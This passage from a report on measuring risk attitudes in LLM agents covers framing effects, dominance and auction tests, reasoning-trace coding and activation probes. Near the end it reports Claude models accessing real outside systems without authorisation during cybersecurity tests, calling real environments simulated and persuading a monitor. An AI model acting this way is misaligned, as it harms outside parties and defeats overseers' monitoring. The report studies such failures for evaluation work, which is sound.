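There may be no way to decide which wording is neutral. *GT-HarmBench* can't show whether the models' true disposition appears with the payoffs or without them. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gives a starker example. In it, 82 models answered two logically equivalent versions of a group decision, choosing a particular option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% of the time in the other.

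In *Framing Matters* (2026), which mainly tests small open models, value-laden language changed decisions much more than a paraphrase did, while vivid storytelling had little more effect than a paraphrase. Evaluators should start by removing words that praise or condemn an action. They can then call the wording neutral with respect to a particular influence they have removed and tested, which is a more modest claim than calling it neutral altogether.

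Reporting results for several baselines is safer than relying on one. Suppose an agent's certainty equivalent for the even chance of $100 is $36, $38, $39 and $41 under four baselines. All four figures are below the gamble's expected value of $50, so the agent looks risk-averse every time, and the evaluator can report a range of $36 to $41. If the last figure were $54, the average would still be only about $42, but the agent would look risk-seeking under one wording. The evaluator should then describe the agent as risk-averse only when naming the wording.

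*Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a model on the two wordings that produce the largest difference in its choices, so that several similar wordings can't hide one that changes the result. The paper also warns that a model can be stable because it ignores the game. An agent that always picks the cautious action would get a perfect score, so stability across wordings supports a claim about preference only if the agent's choices also respond to the payoffs.

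If the agent will have a persona or named tools in deployment, the evaluator should include that persona or those names among the test conditions. A company that plans to give its agent a button called "safe mode" needs to know how the agent responds to that name, even if the response disappears when the button is called X.

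## Testing whether choices follow the payoffs

An agent that picks the cautious action under every wording may be risk-averse or may be ignoring the payoffs. To find out which, an evaluator can change the payoffs until the cautious action is a mistake even for a risk-averse agent.

### Choices that risk aversion cannot explain

An action is dominated if another action leaves the agent better off whatever happens. Suppose the gamble in the $40 example paid $100 or $45 instead of $100 or nothing. The sure $40 would then be dominated, because even the gamble's worse outcome pays more than $40. A risk-averse agent gives up some average payoff to avoid a worse outcome, but this gamble has no outcome worse than the sure $40, so no degree of risk aversion justifies taking the $40.

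Unlike most tests of risk attitude, this one doesn't depend on what odds the agent believes in or on the shape of its utility function. An agent that wrongly puts the chance of the $100 at 1% should still take the gamble. The evaluator only has to assume that the agent prefers more money to less and has read the amounts correctly. If the agent picks the dominated action, one of those assumptions is false, though the choice alone doesn't show which.

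The evaluator can also change the risk and see whether the choice changes. In the original example, with a gamble that pays $100 or nothing, the evaluator can raise the chance of winning in steps from 0% to 100%. A risk-neutral agent switches from the certain $40 to the gamble at 40%. With constant absolute risk aversion, an agent with a = 0.01 switches at about 52%, and one with a = 0.05 at about 87%. At 100% the gamble pays $100 for certain, so every agent that wants money should have switched by then. An agent that never switches is not responding to the odds. If the evaluator tests only part of the range, a very risk-averse agent can look just as unresponsive.

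### Paying to prevent a harmless disaster

Huynh and colleagues used both tests in their shared-pool game, in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. Players see all contributions after each round. The pool's target is 120 units, so an equal split is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. If the pool misses the target, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

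For a player who contributes x units in total, the average payoff is:

Target reached: 40 − x

Target missed: (1 − p) × (40 − x)

When p = 0, a player who contributes 20 units ends up with 20 instead of 40, whether or not the group reaches its target. The contribution doesn't help the other players either, because they keep their money regardless. Generosity therefore explains the contribution no better than risk aversion does.

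Contributing is just as pointless once the pool has reached the 120-unit target or can no longer reach it. If the pool reaches 120 in round 7, a player with 26 units left who contributes 2 in each of the last three rounds finishes with 20 instead of 26. If the pool holds 12 units after round 6, the six players can add at most 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 in the remaining four rounds, for a total of 108. Anything a player contributes after that lowers its payoff if there is no disaster and makes no difference if there is one.

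At a small positive risk, contributing can be rational. When p is 10%, a risk-neutral player would rather contribute nothing and keep 36 units on average, but a risk-averse one might prefer the certain 20 that is left after an equal share of a successful effort. Huynh and colleagues work out how averse it would have to be with a utility function based on constant relative risk aversion, w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where w is the player's final money and γ its degree of risk aversion. The player prefers the certain 20 if:

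20^(1−γ) ≥ 0.9 × 40^(1−γ), which means γ ≥ 0.85

A player with γ = 0.85 is so cautious that it would accept 0.4 units rather than take an even chance of 40 units or nothing. But such a player is possible, so contributions rule out risk aversion at zero risk but not at low risk.

The researchers had six copies of the same model play together, with ten games at each of eleven risk levels. This table shows the average total contribution per player at four of them:

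| Model | 0% risk | 10% risk | 50% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for a risk-neutral group | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 |

At zero risk, all 240 players from four of the five models contributed something. The fifth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed nothing at zero risk and about 20 units at every positive risk, so it responded to whether there was a risk but not to its size. Grok 4.20 contributed more at 90% risk than at 10%, but the difference largely disappeared when the researchers reran the same prompt. Human groups reacted more strongly to the size of the risk in an earlier experiment that Huynh and colleagues cite. Half of them met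 the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

To test play after the outcome was settled, the researchers seated one model with five scripted players who either always contributed 0 or always contributed 4. Contributing nothing is the best reply to both, but a model that doesn't know its partners follow a script may reasonably contribute a little at first to see what they do. That reason no longer applies once the outcome is settled. Claude, Gemini and Luna almost stopped at that point, contributing at most 1.1 more units per game on average. Qwen contributed another 12.1 units with partners who always contributed 0 and 8.1 with partners who always contributed 4. Grok contributed another 11.1 and 16.2 units, respectively.

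The models did respond to some features of the game. With partners who always contributed 0, 2 or 4, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. Risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%. Risk would have explained half the variation for a player who always chose the contribution with the highest expected payoff.

### Goals, habits and unused knowledge

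With risk aversion ruled out at zero risk, the next candidate is the goal. The standard prompt never told the model what it should want. It did state that the group "must" reach its target, and it described a "climate account" and a "disaster". Huynh and colleagues tried a neutral wording without these terms, and then added a statement that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". Average contributions were:

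| Model | Neutral wording, 0% risk | With stated goal, 0% risk | With stated goal, 10% risk | With stated goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The neutral wording changed little, but stating the goal nearly ended zero-risk contributions by Claude and Gemini and cut Qwen's by about three quarters. Claude and Gemini had probably taken reaching the target as their goal. A player with that goal would contribute even at zero risk and stop once the pool had reached 120 or could no longer reach it, and both models largely did this. They kept contributing after the word "must" was removed, so perhaps any threshold in the rules is enough to suggest such a goal.

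However, the added sentence both gave the model a goal and told it to be selfish. An evaluator could separate these effects by telling another set of agents that only the group's total payoff matters. At zero risk, contributing wastes the group's money too, so if the models had only lacked a clear goal, they should stop contributing under either instruction. Huynh and colleagues did not run this version, and they tested only one phrasing of the selfish goal.

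Most models did not weigh the size of the risk, even with a stated goal. Claude and Gemini still contributed about 20 units at both 10% and 90% risk. Only Luna moved from a low contribution to an equal share as the risk rose. Its 7.7 units at 10% risk were wasted, because none of its groups reached the target.

The models may share equally out of habit. The standard prompt contained two hints to do so: it gave the target as an average of 2 per player per round, and it mentioned that a player who contributes 2 every round keeps 20. When the researchers deleted both hints, no model contributed significantly less. Gemini still split the target exactly in 97% of cases, which it could calculate with one division (120 units over 60 payments). The hints had reduced contributions from Qwen and Grok, whose averages rose without them from 18.4 to 34.8 units and from 35.3 to 40 units (Grok's entire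 endowment), respectively.

A fixed routine can also look like recklessness to an evaluator who sees only one kind of game. With five scripted partners who each paid 2 per round, Qwen paid 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth in 47 of 50 games, which left the pool 2 units short. At 90% risk, one more payment would have guaranteed it 20 units if its partners kept paying as before. By skipping the payment, it had 22 units but only a 10% chance of keeping them, for an average of 2.2. Qwen also skipped the last payment at low risk, and in games among its own copies it did so about as often when the payment was needed as when it wasn't, which suggests a routine rather than a taste for risk.

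Some models also failed to act on what they could work out. All five knew the rules, and Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly ranked the two plans in the comprehension test correctly. Their answers almost completely reversed between 10% and 90% risk, but when they played, their contributions changed by at most 1.2 units.

This gap doesn't necessarily show misunderstanding, because an extremely risk-averse model could correctly answer that contributing nothing pays more on average and still choose the certain 20 units. The researchers also did not ask the question at zero risk, though it would have been easy to add, so we don't know whether the models that contributed there would have identified contributing as pointless.

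Faulty addition could explain some of the late payments, because the prompt listed every past contribution but not the pool's total. It is a weaker explanation when the partners never pay, since the pool then contains only the model's own money, though the model still has to work out that the target is out of reach. Printing the running total and the most that players can still add would remove the need for both calculations.

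### Low bids in an auction

In a second-price auction, all bidders submit a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the item at $30 might bid $25 to be careful. The table compares the two bids:

| Highest rival bid | Result of bidding $30 | Result of bidding $25 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | Wins, gains $10 | Wins, gains $10 |
| $28 | Wins, gains $2 | Loses, gains nothing |
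| $35 | Loses, gains nothing | Loses, gains nothing |

The lower bid never does better, and it does worse whenever the highest rival bid falls between $25 and $30. It doesn't reduce the price or protect the bidder from a loss. Bidding one's value is therefore best whatever the bidder's attitude to risk, provided the bidder wants more money, so a low bid can't be a sign of risk aversion.

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran such auctions with three bidders, whose values ranged from $0 to $49. They chose four older models because these still made enough mistakes to study. All four bid too little on average. The researchers then replaced the sealed bid with a price that rose from zero, and at each step they asked the bidder whether to stay or leave. The last bidder left won at the price at which the runner-up had dropped out, so the rule for who wins and what they pay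 was the same. Average bids differed from the bidder's value by these amounts:

| Model | Sealed bid | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

With the rising price, a bidder can see that staying in is safe as long as it leaves when the price reaches its value, and it never has to imagine what its rivals might have bid. The bidders also learned nothing about the item or each other, because the program did not tell them when a rival left. No preference over the payoffs gives a bidder a reason to bid differently in the two formats, so the improvement suggests that the bidders were making a mistake in the sealed format.

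Short explanations also helped. One explained what happens if the bid wins or loses, and that the bid doesn't set the payment. It reduced the average absolute error from $3.20 to $1.29. A shorter one, stating that the bid decides whether you win and not what you pay, reduced it to $1.95. Both effects fall just short of statistical significance after correcting for all twenty prompts tested. Prompts that only asked for more thought didn't help. Asking the models to consider the worst case for each bid left the error about the same, and asking them to predict their rivals' bids raised it from $3.16 to $3.93.

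GPT-4o also failed a version of the companion test. Zhu and colleagues changed the payment rule so that the winner paid its own bid, the second-highest bid or the third-highest bid. Bidding below one's value makes sense only under the first rule, where a winner who bids its full value gains nothing. In theory, bidders should bid above their value under the third rule. GPT-4o bid 82%, 88% and 88% of its value respectively, so it seems to have used much the same rule of thumb in all three auctions.

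The researchers also gave the models risk personas, each with an example. The risk-averse persona would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10. With this persona, the models bid $4.71 below value on average, compared with $2.67 without one. A risk-neutral persona reduced the gap to $1.82. With a risk-seeking persona that would pay $6 for the same toss, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $8.40 above its value on average, while the other models changed less. These results don't show that bids measure risk attitude, even though the bids moved in the expected direction, because a risk-averse bidder would have no reason to lower its bid. The models appear to have associated caution with low numbers.

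The same thing happened in a task without money. Students ranked four schools, and the matching procedure made an honest ranking the best choice for every student. The risk-averse persona raised the share of school pairs ranked in the wrong order from 4.2% to about 18.8%.

Newer models mostly bid their value in the ordinary sealed auction, with an average error of only 3 cents across GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But when the researchers described the same payment rule as a "price to win" set by the highest rival bid, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to about $8.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $0.12 to $2.24, and the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. In many of the cases where Claude Sonnet 5 went wrong, it had worked out the right bid for an auction in which winners pay their own bid. With three bidders, that is two thirds of one's value, or $20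 for an item worth $30. A capable model can therefore look very cautious because it has worked out the best bid for a different auction.

### A famous gamble, cut short

Caution can also break down when the evaluator compares two gambles that the agent priced separately. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models, mostly with their reasoning modes off, what they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds the same amount to the expected value:

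½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The game's expected payoff has no limit, but people typically offer only a small amount to play, and so did most of the models. The researchers ran each model at two settings of temperature, which controls how random its answers are. At the higher temperature, 26 of the 28 models made a finite bid, and the median was $10. At the lower temperature, 25 did, and the median was $20. On this evidence, the models look risk-averse in much the same way as people.

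The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, with a prize of 2²⁰ dollars (about $1 million) if none of them landed heads. The expected value of this version is $21, made up of $1 from each toss and $1 from the final prize. Now 26 of the 28 models at the higher temperature, and 25 at the lower one, gave responses the researchers classed as calculated, meaning a bid of exactly $21 or, in principle, an infinite one.

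A bid of $21 for the short game is reasonable for a risk-neutral player, but it is inconsistent with a bid of $10 for the full game. The two games pay the same if heads comes up within 20 tosses, and otherwise the full game pays at least twice as much. The full game therefore dominates the short one, so no attitude to risk justifies bidding more for the short one. At the higher temperature, at least 13 models bid $10 or less for the full game and 26 gave a calculated response for the short one, so at least 11 must have made this mistake. Doubts about whether anyone could pay an enormous prize hardly explain the mistake, because the prizes differ only when the first 20 tosses are all tails, which happens about once in a million games.

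Huang and colleagues suggest that the low bids may come from a learned convention about what a sensible answer looks like. That seems plausible, since the full game has no finite expected value for a model to report. The models are unlikely to have bid low because they didn't know the expected value, since the researchers had excluded models that could not calculate it. When the prompt asked for the expected value first, 23 of the 28 models still gave finite bids for the full game.

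The models also looked less cautious when the prompt included how much money they had. In another version of the full game, the researchers told the models that they had $100 or $10,000. They classed 13 of the 28 as bidding their whole endowment or an infinite amount. Someone who pays $10,000 to play gets the money back only if the first 13 tosses all land tails, a chance of 1 in 8,192. An evaluator who had used only this version would have described many of the models as extraordinarily bold.

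## Using stated reasoning and internal beliefs to find the cause

A payoff test can show that an agent is making a mistake without showing which one. When Qwen3-235B kept paying into a pool that could no longer reach its target, it may have added incorrectly, treated reaching the target as its goal, or repeated its earlier choices. The agent's written reasoning may help to tell these apart. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends giving it special attention because an agent's intent often appears there before it affects any action. An evaluator with access to the model's internal computations can also use them as evidence of what it believes.

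### Coding a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace is the text that an agent writes while making a decision. To code a trace, the evaluator lists every claim in it about an action, a rule or the state of the game, and uses the rules and the game log to mark each claim true, false or unsupported. A claim is unsupported if neither the rules nor the log shows whether it is true. The evaluator then asks whether the choice would be right for a risk-neutral agent if the false claims were true.

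In this invented trace from the AI development race, the agent is in the same position as in the earlier miscounting example, with two Unsafe choices in four rounds and a maximum risk of 60%. To keep the arithmetic short, this race is certain to end after the fifth round. The agent writes, "I lead by 5 steps to 4.5. The rival will probably play Unsafe. A third Unsafe choice always causes a setback. I will play Safe."

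| Claim | Rules and log | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leads by 5 steps to 4.5 | The log has the same figures | True |
| The rival will probably play Unsafe | Nothing settles what the rival will do | Unsupported |
| A third Unsafe choice always causes a setback | The chance is 60% × 3/5 = 36% | False |

Under the real rules, Safe is worth about 43 points and Unsafe about 69, as before. If the invented rule were true, Unsafe would leave the agent with nothing, so Safe would be the better choice. The invented rule is therefore enough to explain the cautious choice.

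The unsupported claim matters too. If the agent had expected its rival to play Safe, Safe would have been worth about 82 points and Unsafe about 70, even under the real rules, so the choice would have been right without any false claim. The evaluator should therefore repeat the calculation with the unsupported claim reversed to see how much the result depends on it.

A false claim that could explain a choice may not have caused it. A very risk-averse agent might play Safe here even if it knew the rules, because Unsafe raises the chance of losing everything from 24% to 36%. The evaluator can correct the false claim and give the agent the same position again. If the agent now plays Unsafe, the invented rule probably caused it to play Safe the first time.

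*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) describes a similar code for labelling players' statements in a bluffing game as true, false or neutral, with guesses and opinions counted as neutral. A statement also counts as true if it was correct when the speaker learned it. That rule makes sense for detecting lies, but a test of misunderstanding should count outdated statements as false, because an agent that gives its balance from three rounds ago has lost track of the state.

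### Blind coding and model judges

Coders should not know which model or condition a trace comes from. They should also label the claims before they see the final choice, or they may search harder for errors when the choice looks odd. The sample should include ordinary choices as well as odd ones, since false claims explain little about the odd choices if they are just as common in traces that end in ordinary ones.

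Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed much of this advice in *The Collaboration Tax*, a study of paired agents that each saw half of a puzzle. Four experts coded 100 transcripts, half of them failures, without knowing the model or the score. Their guidelines stated that a wrong final answer is not in itself a false claim. A test of risk attitudes needs the same rule, because otherwise every cautious choice would count as evidence of a misreading.

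The experts agreed least on whether a transcript contained fabricated claims. Their agreement on this had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.398, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was between 0.567 and 0.694 for the other three questions. Evaluators should report kappa because raw agreement can flatter the coders. Suppose two coders each find a false claim in 20% of traces and agree on 80% of all traces:

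Agreement expected by chance: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68

Kappa: (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

One transcript in the paper shows why fabricated claims are hard to spot. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed eight walls on a street map but misplaced six because it had swapped rows and columns. The other two lay on the diagonal, where the swap makes no difference. Its partner corrected some coordinates but did not question the walls, and the two agents planned their route around them. A detour around a wall that isn't there could easily look like caution, and a coder would have to check every coordinate to find the error.

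A language model can do this checking on a larger scale. The automated judge in the same study agreed with the experts' majority verdict on fabricated claims with a kappa of 0.707, higher than the experts' agreement with one another. This doesn't show that the judge is a better coder than the experts, because a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's. But the agreement is high enough for a judge to code most of the traces while people check a sample.

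The judge needs the rules and the log as well as the trace. In *MeepleLM* (2026), a study of simulated board-game reviews, the judge had the full rulebook and typically found 10 to 20 checkable claims per review. It accepted claims that followed from the rules even if the rulebook did not state them outright.

Searching for keywords is a poor way to find an agent's stated reasons. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a cybersecurity test in which some agents declined steps they considered "too dangerous". A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few of these refusals but missed others that were worded differently. The researchers recommend using language models as judges, with human oversight, and suggest giving the judge an "other" category for unexpected patterns.

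### Poker errors that lean towards caution

An agent can also get its facts right and draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, looked for such errors in Texas Hold'em poker. A player facing a bet can fold and give up the hand, call by matching the bet, or raise it. Before each action, the agent had to write down four things: its equity (roughly its chance of winning the hand), the pot odds, a rule and its decision. The pot odds are the chance of winning at which a call breaks even:

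pot odds = amount to call ÷ (pot + amount to call)

The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. Wang calculated a reference action with nearly the same rule, but used equity from simulations instead of the agent's estimate.

Claude Haiku 4.5 played 150 hands and chose the reference action in 62.1% of its 1,928 readable decisions. Of the 653 errors that Wang could classify, 37.8% involved an equity estimate that was off by more than 0.15. In another 33.4%, the agent misapplied the rule it had just written down, and the remaining 28.8% were close calls.

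In one poker hand, the agent put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule required a raise when equity was above 0.217, but the agent called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". A coder looking only for false claims would have missed this error, so the evaluator should also check whether the decision follows from the agent's own figures.

In 99.5% of the misapplications, the agent erred on the cautious side by calling, folding or checking (staying in without betting) when the rule required a raise. Raising puts more chips at stake, so an evaluator who saw only the actions could infer strong risk aversion. Wang argues that an agent unable to compare the numbers would err about equally often in both directions, and attributes the pattern to hedging, in which phrases like "a weak hand" override the calculation.

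This pattern is weaker evidence of hedging than it seems. Raising is the boldest action available, so any departure from a required raise looks cautious. When there is no bet to match, the pot odds are zero and the rule requires a raise with any equity above 0.05, which almost every hand has. Even random errors could therefore have been mostly cautious. The rule also came from the prompt and is crude by the standards of good poker, so the agent may sometimes have had sound reasons to ignore it.

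When Wang told the agent to apply the rule mechanically, misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, so the override depends partly on the instructions. But a firm instruction could suppress a verbal habit, a dislike of risk or a player's own judgement, and the result doesn't show which of these caused the override.

The causes were different in DeepSeek-Reasoner, a reasoning model. Only 8.4% of its classified errors involved misapplying the rule, while 51.5% involved bad equity estimates. About four fifths of its large equity errors were underestimates. An agent that underestimates its equity will also tend to play cautiously, so two models could look equally risk-averse when one doesn't use its equity estimates and the other's estimates are too low.

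Wang also tested whether agents carry out the decisions they state. When a program inferred the decision from free text, 26.4% of Haiku's actions appeared to contradict it, compared with 0.7% when the decision was on a labelled line. The program had often mistaken an action that the agent mentioned and then rejected for its decision, so evaluators should ask for a labelled decision.

### Reading beliefs from activations

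While a language model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a known fact from these numbers. For the $40 example, an evaluator could record a model's activations on many prompts with different odds, train a probe to predict the odds, and test it on new prompts. If the probe is usually accurate but predicts 30% on a prompt that states a 50% chance, the model may have misread that prompt.

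*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* uses such probes on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss in games with hidden information, such as an opponent's strategy or card, and compares the probes' readings with the models' answers to direct questions. It describes an observation-belief gap, between the facts of the game and what the model believes about them, and a belief-action gap, between those beliefs and the model's choices.

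The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five comparisons, so a model that fails a comprehension question may still hold the right information internally. But it may not use that information when it acts. In games with two actions, the best reply to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of cases.

That figure may be partly due to the probe itself. The probe had to decode the opponent's strategy, which mostly requires counting past moves, and a similar classifier that saw only the game record did almost as well. But the models also failed to make good use of the beliefs they stated when asked, and that result didn't involve a probe.

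Part of the belief-action gap came from the models' bias toward the letter A. The models often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best reply to the decoded belief, but they gave B a much lower probability when B was the best reply. In a lottery test where A is the sure payment, a probe could show that such a model had represented the odds correctly, so the evaluator would look for the cause in the step from belief to action.

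The researchers shifted the activations towards a different belief to test whether the models used the decoded beliefs. In the two-action games, this moved play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In a poker game, the result for gpt-oss was close to chance. So a probe can find information that has little influence on the model's choice.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal on grids with walls, with the whole grid in the prompt. To investigate apparent navigation failures, they used a probe to decode the model's beliefs about what each cell contained. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, ranging from 37.4% to 88.4% across grid sizes and wall densities. Many moves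 that looked aimless may therefore have been reasonable steps on a mistaken map.

The decoded maps were rough, though. A linear probe identified only 39% of cells correctly, and the researchers had to use a small neural network to reach about 70%. A more flexible probe can compute some of the map itself, so its output is weaker evidence of what the model believes. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map (about 87% against 82.5%), the reverse of what we would expect if the map exactly matched the model's beliefs. The researchers think this is because they forced a blurred estimate of the agent's and goal's positions into single cells. Editing the activations at a single layer did not change the model's actions, so the evidence linking the map to the moves is still only correlational.

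In the same study, the agent made an error that had more to do with the goal than the map. The researchers placed a key on grids that had no door to unlock. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, though an observer might think the agent was being careful and collecting the key in case it needed one.

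### Agreement by chance

An agent's action can match its stated belief by luck. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) measured how often this happens. They had three small open models play five games with hidden information. At each decision, they asked the model for an action and then, in a separate call, for its belief about the opponent's hidden state. They counted how often the action was a best reply to that belief.

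On average, the models chose a best reply to their stated beliefs between 39% and 53% of the time, compared with about 36% to 38% for random play. The chance level varied widely between games, from 12% in Liar's Dice to 50% in a very simple form of poker. Where the actions mostly responded to the state of the game, agreement with stated beliefs was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen, 17 points above for Mistral and 4 points below for OLMo, so OLMo's stated beliefs did not help explain its choices.

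If an agent always takes the same action, agreement between its actions and its stated beliefs doesn't show that it uses those beliefs. For example, an agent that always plays Safe will agree with its beliefs 80% of the time if they favour Safe in 80% of positions. Kingston and colleagues examined 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which a near-optimal player would vary its action with the state. In 10 of them, the model's action did not vary with the state.

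They advise evaluators to withhold the score in such cases and to say why. Their own program withheld 57 of 180 belief scores under a somewhat different rule. In some cases the model had given the same action and the same belief whatever it saw, and in others the games had varied too little to test it.

Some of this rigidity came from the temperature setting. The researchers first ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely reply. When they raised the temperature to 0.2, the number of combinations with a constant action fell from 16 to 5 of the 46 they could assess. A model that always picks the cautious action at temperature 0 may therefore prefer it only slightly.

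The prompts may also partly explain the low agreement. The question about beliefs assumed an opponent with no weaknesses to exploit, while the request for an action did not describe the opponent. An evaluator who compares beliefs with actions should use the same description of the opponent in both prompts.

### When a false belief is not the whole cause

A false belief can also be convenient for the model that holds it. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Because the models often described their surroundings as simulated, the company concluded that they had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. On that account, their actions would have been acceptable if the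 belief had been true.

In September, Anthropic revised this account and added a fourth incident. It wrote that it should not have relied only on what the models said to make such strong claims about what they believed. It now identified two problems. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete the task.

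Claude Mythos 5 kept calling its surroundings simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. When separate copies of the model saw the same evidence one piece at a time, they mostly recognised it as real. Clearer signs of reality made the model more likely to admit that it might cause harm, but they did not significantly change its actions. It held back in most cases only when the evidence was conclusive. Its stated belief therefore cannot fully explain what it did.

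Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Signs that the model lacked permission greatly reduced its harmful actions, while further signs that the company was real did not. An evaluator who asked only whether the model knew its target was real would have missed the assumption behind its harmful actions. Anthropic still considers the model's conduct reckless, because it hardly ever questioned whether it had permission.

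An agent that bets everything in a game and writes that the money is imaginary may have misread the stakes, or it may be making an excuse to keep playing. If it keeps betting after the evaluator makes the stakes clear, the false belief probably did not cause the betting.

The same excuses can mislead a model judge. Anthropic found that one kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. Asking the model afterwards is also unreliable, because its answers changed with the wording of the question and it admitted possible harm more often when told that its reply would stay private. Tools for interpreting activations hinted at some unstated doubts, but Anthropic treats these hints as weak evidence because the tools can produce false explanations.

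Written reasoning can also omit the real cause. An agent that picks the sure payment because it favours options labelled A is unlikely to say so. It may instead write a sensible paragraph about avoiding losses, and a coder would find no false claims in it.

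## Measuring the preference that remains

Measuring an agent's caution is worthwhile once an evaluator has ruled out the likely misreadings, or at least estimated how common they are. The usual tool is a price list, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between the same gamble and a sure amount that rises with each choice.

### Estimating a certainty equivalent

Suppose an agent chooses between an even chance of $100 or nothing and each of five sure amounts, 50 times per amount. These invented results show how often it takes the sure money:

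| Sure amount | $20 | $30 | $40 | $50 | $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure choices | 2% | 18% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The certainty equivalent is where the sure choices reach 50%. Here that happens somewhere between $30 and $40, and a straight line between those two results gives a rough estimate:

30 + 10 × (50 − 18) / (62 − 18) ≈ $37

A logistic curve uses all five results. If x is the sure amount, the curve is:

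P(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁x)))

It crosses 50% where β₀ + β₁x = 0. Fitting it to these results gives β₀ ≈ −8.2 and β₁ ≈ 0.22, so:

CE = −β₀ / β₁ ≈ $37

The gamble is worth $50 on average, so the risk premium is about $13.

Mikaelson and colleagues fit the same kind of curve. In most of their tests, they show each sure amount in a separate prompt, so the model can't use the range of the list as a hint, and they present the two options in both orders. When they pool results across tasks, they leave out any list in which the model takes a smaller sure amount clearly more often than a larger one. They also leave out lists in which it chooses wrongly at either end of the list, for instance by taking a sure amount no larger than the gamble's worse payoff.

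Qwen3-8B made that last mistake with some dollar gambles, choosing the sure amount all the way to the bottom of the list. On those gambles, the fitted curve alone would have made the model look as risk-averse as the scale allows. A price list should therefore include the end points, even though a sensible agent's answers there are obvious.

### Correcting for misreading

The 62% at $40 may combine runs in which the agent understood the gamble with runs in which it misread the odds. If m is the share of runs with a misreading, then:

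observed safe share = (1 − m) × share among those who understand + m × share among those who do not

Suppose a quiz suggests that m = 0.3, and that the agent takes the $40 in 90% of the runs where it has misread the odds. Writing s for the safe share among runs with a correct reading:

0.62 = 0.7 × s + 0.3 × 0.9

s = (0.62 − 0.27) / 0.7 = 0.50

When this agent understands the gamble, it chooses a certain $40 over the gamble half the time, so its certainty equivalent is $40 and its risk premium is $10. It is still risk-averse, but misreading the gamble accounted for about a fifth of the measured premium.

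If the evaluator has a quiz answer for every run, they can look directly at the runs with right answers and don't need the formula. The formula is for cases where the quiz and the choices come from separate runs. The evaluator then has to get the 90% another way. If the common mistake is to read the chance as 30%, for example, the evaluator can state a 30% chance in the prompt and see how often the agent takes the $40.

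The result depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Share of runs with a misreading | Safe share among them | Corrected safe share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 55% |
| 30% | 90% | 50% |
| 60% | 90% | 20% |
| 30% | 50% | 67% |

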